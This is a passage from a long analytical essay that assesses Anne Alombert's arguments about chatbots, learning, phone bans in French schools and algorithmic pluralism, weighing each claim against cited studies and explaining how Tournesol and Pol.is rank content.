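She also mentions American lawsuits over teenagers who discussed suicide with chatbots. There are now more such lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had assisted or failed to discourage suicide. These are allegations, and little can be inferred about ordinary use from a court case about a few terrible outcomes. But average effects like those in the four-week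 trial can fail to show such outcomes at all.

### Search engine or chatbot?

*Pour la démocratie, l'électrochoc des technologies numériques* (Dupont, *Le Monde*, 28 June 2025) reports Alombert's argument that using a chatbot takes much less mental effort than using a search engine. Someone using a search engine has to turn a thought into keywords, judge which sites look reliable, decide where to click, and remember one page while reading the next. With ChatGPT, she says, the user gets *prêt-à-penser*, ready-to-wear thinking, and "decides nothing for himself".

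French parents have been asking whether phone bans improve pupils' results. A parent who types "phone ban school results study" into a search engine has already decided that studies are what matter. The search might return a ministry leaflet, a newspaper column and some research. *Ill Communication* by Beland and Murphy (2016) reports that test scores rose after English schools banned phones, mostly among the weakest pupils, but *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools* by Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) reports no change. A parent who reads both has to work out why two competent teams disagree, and whether a French *collège* is more like an English school or a Swedish one.

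A chatbot given the same question will probably reply, correctly, that the evidence is mixed, with some gains for weaker pupils. That may well be a better answer than a hurried parent would have found, since many people stop at the first search result. But the parent has not chosen the sources or noticed that they disagree, and would struggle to defend the answer at a school meeting.

Alombert told *Le Monde* that language models do not look for information. This part of her case was already out of date when the article appeared, because ChatGPT had been able to search the web and give links since the autumn of 2024. She could reply that hardly anyone follows those links. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, observes that users have less reason to move from link to link once they have a single answer. The Pew Research Center (2025) found in *Google Users Are Less Likely to Click on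 Links When an AI Summary Appears in the Results* that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary, and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of those visits.

Melumad and Yun (2025) tested the effect on learning in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning*. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, people read up on a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had learned from a chatbot's summary wrote shorter and less original advice than those who had used web links, even when the underlying facts were the same. This is good evidence for Alombert's claim and for her explanation, that chatbot users skip the work of finding and combining sources.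 However, participants had no particular reason to care about the subject, and someone who did might have kept asking questions.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

On 1 July 2025 the French government launched a plan to spread AI among businesses under the slogan "Osez l'IA!" (dare to use AI). Alombert compared it with Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "dare to know". Kant mocked the man who doesn't need to think as long as he can pay, and she added that today he would be paying for ChatGPT. Her evidence was a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which she has cited repeatedly since.

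For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues recruited 54 people from universities around Boston and divided them into three equal groups. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third unaided. Each person attended three sessions and wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity. Signals from different brain regions were most strongly coordinated in the unaided group, less so in the search group, and least in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

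The claim that people cannot recover afterwards rests on a fourth session, months later, to which only 18 participants returned. Nine former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, while the other nine, who had previously written unaided, used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker coordination than practised unaided writers had shown, and the researchers called this "cognitive debt".

Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *MIT Researchers Say Using ChatGPT Can Rot Your Brain. The Truth Is a Little More Complicated*, point out a simpler explanation. The unaided writers had got used to the task after doing it three times, while the other nine were trying it without help for the first time. Stankovic, Hirche, Kollatzsch and Doetsch (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that the sample was small and question the analysis of the brain recordings and the consistency of the reported results.

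Alombert's account of the study has become more careful. In July 2025, relying on a summary in the review *Le Grand Continent*, she wrote that ChatGPT causes "cerebral atrophy". The study does not show this. Atrophy is a loss of tissue, whereas an electrode cap measures activity during a task, which is naturally lower when the task is easier. The MIT researchers had asked journalists not to write of brain damage. By June 2026 she was conceding that the study "may not be representative", though she still said it showed that people accustomed to ChatGPT find it much harder to write alone. Nine people tested once are too little evidence for that claim.

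### Taking the chatbot away

School exams are a better test because they measure what pupils can do once the help is removed. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. All the pupils had the same mathematics lessons, then practised with only their notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that teachers had helped to adapt. The adapted version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

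| Practice with | Practice score, compared with notes only | Later exam without help, compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Adapted tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer, and afterwards they did not think they had learned any less. This is a measurable form of proletarianisation, and much stronger evidence for Alombert's argument than the brain recordings. The result in the last row is awkward for everyone, though, because the tutor did no harm but didn't measurably improve exam results either, despite the excellent practice scores.

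In their conversation, Verdier said that everyone worries about cheating, but that it is also extremely common for French students to load their course into an AI model and have it coach them for exams. "Exactly", Alombert replied, and said teachers should encourage such active uses. This concedes more than she made it sound, because elsewhere in the conversation she had insisted that the problem lies in the design of the technology more than in its use. If the same chatbot can help one student learn and make another dependent on it, then how students use it matters a good deal.

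Newer trials suggest that both matter. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did far better than people who had the assistant write the code, although they may already have been keener learners. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025) tested a carefully designed AI tutor on 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor as from a well-taught class on the same material, and in less time. Each comparison covered a single lesson with a test straight afterwards, so it is little evidence of how much they remembered months later.

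### What she wants from schools

Alombert's first piece of advice is that children should learn to write with a pencil, handle syntax and construct an argument before they write prompts, just as they should count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they get a calculator. Verdier compared this with the French navy, whose officers begin their training under sail.

Research on calculators partly supports her. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* and found that calculators generally did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills and often improved them, except in fourth grade (age nine or ten), when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. A chatbot covers far more of the curriculum than a calculator, and it is much harder to say at what age someone has finished learning to write.

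She also says teachers should give marks for the singularity of a student's interpretation and the collective side of the work, rather than for individual performance on standard exercises, because "what is singular and collective cannot be automated". Standard exercises are vulnerable to AI cheating. For *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham, Clarke and Roesch secretly submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them and on average gave them higher grades than real students got.

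But a student can ask a chatbot for an eccentric reading of Racine as easily as for a conventional one, and a group can divide a project among its members' chatbots. Answering questions about the work in a room with other people is hard to automate. Her proposal would be stronger if she said so, though she would then have to address how much of teachers' time this would take. She also claims, more modestly, that students will be less tempted to hand the work to a chatbot if teachers value the students' own interpretations, which seems plausible.

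She rejects replacing teachers with AI. She argues that adaptive learning software assesses individual, standardised skills, whereas knowledge is something people share and each make their own. The Harvard result does not refute this, since its tests measured those kinds of skills, but it does make her position harder to defend in a school that can't find a physics teacher.

Alombert takes a middle line on phones in schools. Her September 2024 article in *Acteurs publics* was titled "Take phones out of classrooms, but not without rethinking the school's function". That month, France began a "digital pause", which Morel and Laubie (2024), in *'Digital pause'*, describe as a trial in 180 *collèges*, with more than 50,000 pupils aged 11 to 15 going without their phones for the whole school day. The government has since gone ahead with a ban. According to Éduscol's *Portable en pause*, it has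 applied in *collèges* since December 2025 and extends to *lycées* from the 2026 school year.

Research from England gives some support to her caution about phone bans on their own. *School Phone Policies and Their Association with Mental Wellbeing, Phone Use, and Social Media Use* (Goodyear, Randhawa, Adab and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 secondary schools, some with strict phone rules and some with permissive ones. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during the school day, but their total weekly use and their wellbeing were about the same as at the permissive schools.

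Alombert told *Le Monde* that schools kept teaching children to read and write after radio, cinema and television had become the main ways of publishing, but hardly taught them to analyse a broadcast. She thinks this left citizens more dependent on those who controlled these media. She wants pupils to learn how their feeds and chatbots work and who profits from them. She calls this a technical culture, a term she takes from Simondon, and told Verdier and Lemoine that how to teach it "remains to be invented".

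## What she proposes instead

Alombert blames most of the damage on who owns the algorithms and how the owners make money. In her February 2025 essay for La Vie des idées, she attributed the risks less to digital technology than to its "appropriation" by near-monopolies. She compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia, her favourite example of a contributory platform (a service whose users build knowledge or decisions together). Wikipedia's contributors argue over articles under published rules and readers can correct them, whereas ChatGPT's users type a request and receive a result, with no say in how the system works.

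If she is right, a change of owner or business model should remove most of the harm. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They filled a simulated social network with chatbots that had no advertising or recommendation algorithm. The bots still sorted themselves into like-minded groups, a few accounts still drew most of the attention, and the most partisan voices still spread furthest. Bots are a poor substitute for people, but the result suggests that following and reposting can cause some of the harm even without advertising or a recommendation algorithm.

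### Letting users choose who ranks

Alombert's main proposal is algorithmic pluralism, which would oblige large platforms to let users choose recommendation algorithms made by others. She set it out in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (2024), a note for the Conseil national du numérique. French politicians were then proposing to ration mobile data, and she replied that the state should limit the power of platforms before restricting citizens' habits.

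A platform such as TikTok both stores videos and decides which ones people see. Alombert told Le Monde (2025) that anyone can publish, but that the company's choice of what to show raises a serious problem of pluralism. ARTICLE 19 (2023), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, proposed separating the two functions, and Alombert builds on that idea.

Under her scheme, TikTok would keep storing videos and removing illegal ones, but a newspaper, a university, a political party or a group of jazz musicians could run its own ranking program and publish its criteria. A user who chose the musicians' ranking would see videos in that order. Users could stay with TikTok's own ranking or switch between rankings, as a reader can buy the conservative *Le Figaro* one day and *L'Humanité* the next. The law would require TikTok to give these groups access, and an independent regulator, subject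 to the courts, would set the terms.

Her proposal is modelled on telephone "unbundling", which forced France Télécom to let rival companies use its copper lines. Alombert accepts that platforms might deserve compensation, as in telecoms, provided that small organisations could afford the price. She also makes the legal argument that since platforms say they are not publishers, they should not impose an editorial line. American courts may disagree, since the Supreme Court treated curating feeds as a form of expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but that ruling does not apply in Europe.

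The Conseil national du numérique's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) lists five ways to open up the networks, from mildest to most demanding.

| Measure | What users could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More settings | Choose among feeds that the platform offers | The platform still designs every option |
| Browser extensions | See other recommendations on the platform's own page | Platforms' terms of use |
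| Middleware | Put an outside ranking or moderation program between the network and the screen | The program needs technical access |
| Outside apps | Read the network through another developer's app | Twitter and Reddit now charge such apps high prices |
| Unbundling | Choose a separate provider for each function | Providers need a right of access |

European law already requires a small part of the first measure. The Digital Services Act obliges the largest online platforms to offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user. Even this has been hard to enforce. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam had to order Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the alternative.

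### From the Conseil to Parliament

The Conseil national du numérique (2020) had already studied interoperability, which lets different services work together, and found it desirable but complicated to put into practice and not enough on its own. Alombert added that the purpose of opening up services was to allow rankings that reflect people's considered judgements.

She and Jean Cattan, the Conseil's secretary general, made the case in The Conversation in January 2024. The Conseil's paper followed in February, written for the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the future of news that had heard Alombert and the economist Joëlle Toledano. Alombert's note came out in March, and in April she published "La démocratie à l'épreuve de l'IA" (democracy put to the test by AI) in AOC. The consultation took up the proposal in its final report that September.

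On 25 September 2024, an open letter in *Le Monde*, *For Algorithmic Pluralism!*, called for letting users configure their feeds and letting outside firms add features. It also called for similar rules of openness for generative AI. Alombert signed it, as did Tournesol, ARTICLE 19, the president of the telecoms regulator Arcep, the heads of Radio France and Arte France, and executives linked to *Le Figaro* and *Ouest-France*. The range of support is impressive, though news organisations have an obvious interest in taking the ranking of news away from Meta and TikTok.

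Alombert returned to the subject in AOC in March 2025 with "Alternatives aux réseaux anti-sociaux" (alternatives to anti-social networks), shortly before the Assemblée nationale began an inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. The Conseil national du numérique (2025) prepared a note for the inquiry that June, which linked to this article and to her 2024 note.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Laure Miller, called algorithmic pluralism "indispensable" when she presented her recommendations to the Assemblée nationale. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the report of 11 September 2025 recommends making it an obligation in European Union law, on the model of media pluralism. TikTok (2025) replied that it already works to keep recommendations from becoming too narrow or repetitive. That may be true, but TikTok would still decide what counts as narrow.

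Miller also recommended banning social networks for children under 15. The Assemblée voted for a bill to do this in January 2026, so deputies acted first on the kind of restriction that Alombert had wanted to come second. Algorithmic pluralism depends mostly on the EU. The Conseil national du numérique's *Musk is not our project here is another one* identifies two opportunities there: remedies under the Digital Services Act and the 2026 revision of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies.

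Alombert was still campaigning in 2026. In Montreal on 31 March, she discussed legal and technical ways to diversify recommendations on platforms such as YouTube, as recorded in the Digital Writing Research Laboratory's *A discussion with Anne Alombert*. In June she was still describing algorithmic pluralism as a proposal. Meanwhile, some of its supporters are building their own networks. At a hearing of a later Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's digital dependencies, a speaker said alternatives were beginning to work and mentioned the European project Eurosky.

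### How Tournesol and Pol.is calculate

Alombert's usual example of a better ranking is Tournesol, a non-profit platform led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Its users see two videos and judge which one is better, and by how much, on criteria such as reliability, clarity and importance. Fageot, Farhadkhani, Hoang and Villemaud (2024) explain the mathematics in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*.

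Suppose a user compares three videos about vaccines. She puts A ahead of B by 4 points, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 8. Her answers don't quite fit together, because 4 and 1 make 5. In a simplified version of the method, the program finds the scores whose gaps come closest to all three answers (by least squares) and makes the scores add up to zero. With three videos, each score is the sum of that video's margins divided by three:

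- A: (4 + 8) / 3 = 4
- B: (−4 + 1) / 3 = −1
- C: (−1 − 8) / 3 = −3

The program then combines different people's scores. If five users give video A scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and −10, the one hostile account pulls the average down to 1.2, but the median stays at 4. Tournesol uses more complex variants of the median, which also keep a video's score near zero until enough people have rated it.

Alombert likes that a video with few views can do well, but someone has to find it first. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching each day's uploads once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour days. Volunteers can therefore rank a selection of good videos but can't search the whole catalogue.

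Pol.is, another of her examples, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, but cannot reply to them. *Polis* (2021), by Small, Bjorkegren, Erkkilä and colleagues, describes how the program groups people who vote alike and then, for each statement, multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction when there are few votes.

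In a town's debate on traffic, the votes might reveal a group of 80 people, mostly drivers, and a group of 20, mostly cyclists. "Remove the cycle lanes" wins 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. "Lower the speed limit near schools" wins 70% and 65%. An ordinary vote puts removing the lanes first, by 78 votes to 69. Pol.is multiplies the two groups' percentages, which gives 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for removing the lanes and 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 for the speed limit, so the speed limit ranks first. This method protects the smaller group, but it can also favour bland statements that commit nobody to anything.

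X, formerly Twitter, uses a related principle for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. A note generally appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Private ownership therefore does not rule out this sort of algorithm, even at a company as far from Alombert's idea of a contributory institution as Elon Musk's. But X uses a different system for its main feed.

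### Would a different feed help, and who would pay?

The best evidence that outside rankings can make a difference comes from Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. It used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes.

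The experiment did not need X's cooperation, which shows that outside ranking is technically feasible, at least in a browser. Most people scroll in phone apps, where browser extensions generally don't work, so Alombert has a good case for a legal right of access. But the experiment also shows how an outside ranker could make matters worse. She would allow political parties to run rankings, and a party might well want its supporters angrier.

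She answers that regulators could penalise harmful business models and support public-interest rankings. Even well-meant choices have drawbacks, however. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that ranking posts by what Twitter users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content but could reinforce echo chambers. Readers of *L'Humanité* who choose its ranking may see better articles and fewer opinions they dislike. Alombert would reply that they would at least know whose selection they were reading.

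It is also unclear how many people would switch. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users' political attitudes did not measurably change, but they spent much less time on the platforms. A chronological feed is a weak competitor because it does not select good posts, but the drop in use suggests that habitual users will not easily give up a feed built to hold their attention.

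Privacy is a further difficulty. Alombert cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, as a reason to distrust platforms. The data leaked through an outside app that Facebook had allowed to collect information about its users' friends. A law that opens feeds to outsiders would need to limit what rankers learn about users, which would make it harder to personalise recommendations.

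The Conseil left open who should pay, mentioning extra advertising, volunteers and subscriptions. The telecoms comparison doesn't help here, because France Télécom's rivals had customers who paid a monthly bill, whereas most people pay nothing for a feed. Alombert's other comparison, with public radio and television, is more promising, because public broadcasters have money, editors and a duty to serve people of different opinions. A few rankings run by organisations like Radio France seem much more likely to last than hundreds run by enthusiasts.

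### Small models and a collective fund

Alombert wants small, specialised generative AI models that can run locally on controlled data and that automate only tasks people have collectively agreed to automate. She told La Grande Conversation that developing artificial general intelligence is not sustainable economically, ecologically or socially. Her example of an alternative is a tool she helped develop that transcribes recorded talks and lets researchers jump to the moment when someone says a particular word, but leaves them to write their own conclusions.

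Small models can do jobs like this very well. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Zhao, Wang, Abid and colleagues trained small open models for 31 narrow tasks and found that they beat GPT-4 by an average of ten points. The researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of training, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but specialising does give small models an advantage.

Small models are weaker at general work. Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *Frontier AI Performance Becomes Accessible on Consumer Hardware Within a Year* that models able to run on a home computer trail the best ones by a year or less. If that still holds, a good home model in late 2026 can do roughly what the leading companies' models did in 2025. But the leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A hospital could reasonably use a small model to sort its letters, but someone who wants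 a system to investigate an unfamiliar problem will still choose a large one.

Lemoine raised a complication when he described distillation, the training of small models to imitate large ones. If the best small models learn this way, they reduce people's dependence on big companies but don't end it, because someone still has to build the large model. A hospital running a small model on its own computers would at least be safe from sudden changes in price or policy.

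Alombert and Giraud proposed a collective fund in their 2024 book. Large AI companies would pay into it because they have trained their models on other people's work. The fund would finance good-quality content, contributory platforms and algorithms designed for public benefit. Alombert says that if paying every author separately is too complicated, a democratically managed common fund could be used instead.

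France has done something similar since 1985. Buyers of blank cassettes, and later of phones and memory cards, pay a levy to compensate artists for private copying, and the law reserves a quarter of the money for cultural projects. Nobody has to count each copied song, but somebody still has to set the rate. The Conseil's 2024 paper explains that this is difficult for AI because nobody could say how much of a model's performance came from its data and how much from computing power or design. The Conseil therefore wanted independent research on the value of data before anyone settled how to pay for it, and warned that fixing terms too early would favour the richest companies. A fund could start with a modest rate, openly set as a political choice, and revise it later, but Alombert has not said what that rate should be.

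### Deceptive design, alignment and side effects

Alombert would also extend the European ban on "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, to chatbots that say "I". A regulator would have trouble proving the deception, because Cohn and colleagues found that the pronoun alone had little effect on trust. Two of her other suggestions look easier to apply: chatbots would give their sources by default, and users would have a right to choose how a chatbot addresses them.

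Lemoine and Verdier suggested that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, might be taking ethics more seriously than its rivals. Verdier mentioned its "constitutional AI", which he took to mean aligning models with the Constitution of the United States. The constitution is actually a set of principles that Anthropic wrote for its models. Alombert agreed that alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow chosen values, matters. But she said that people would first have to agree on the values, and that a company that gives teenagers a chatbot to capture their attention, feelings and data is not behaving morally, however well aligned the chatbot is.

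Anthropic has used Pol.is, one of Alombert's favourite tools, to let the public help choose a chatbot's rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, then trained a model on the result. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about as well on other tests. This increased public participation, but the company still decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers. It also did not ask participants whether the product should exist, which is the question Alombert wants to settle first.

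She asked why digital companies do not study side effects before mass release, as drug companies must. The comparison is imperfect because chatbots change every few months and have almost unlimited uses, unlike an approved drug, which stays the same and treats a named condition. A full drug-style trial of every version would be out of date before it ended. But Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT shows that researchers can measure loneliness and dependence in the time a company might spend preparing a release. A regulator could require this kind of trial for the riskiest products, such as a companion app for teenagers, without delaying a program that transcribes lectures.
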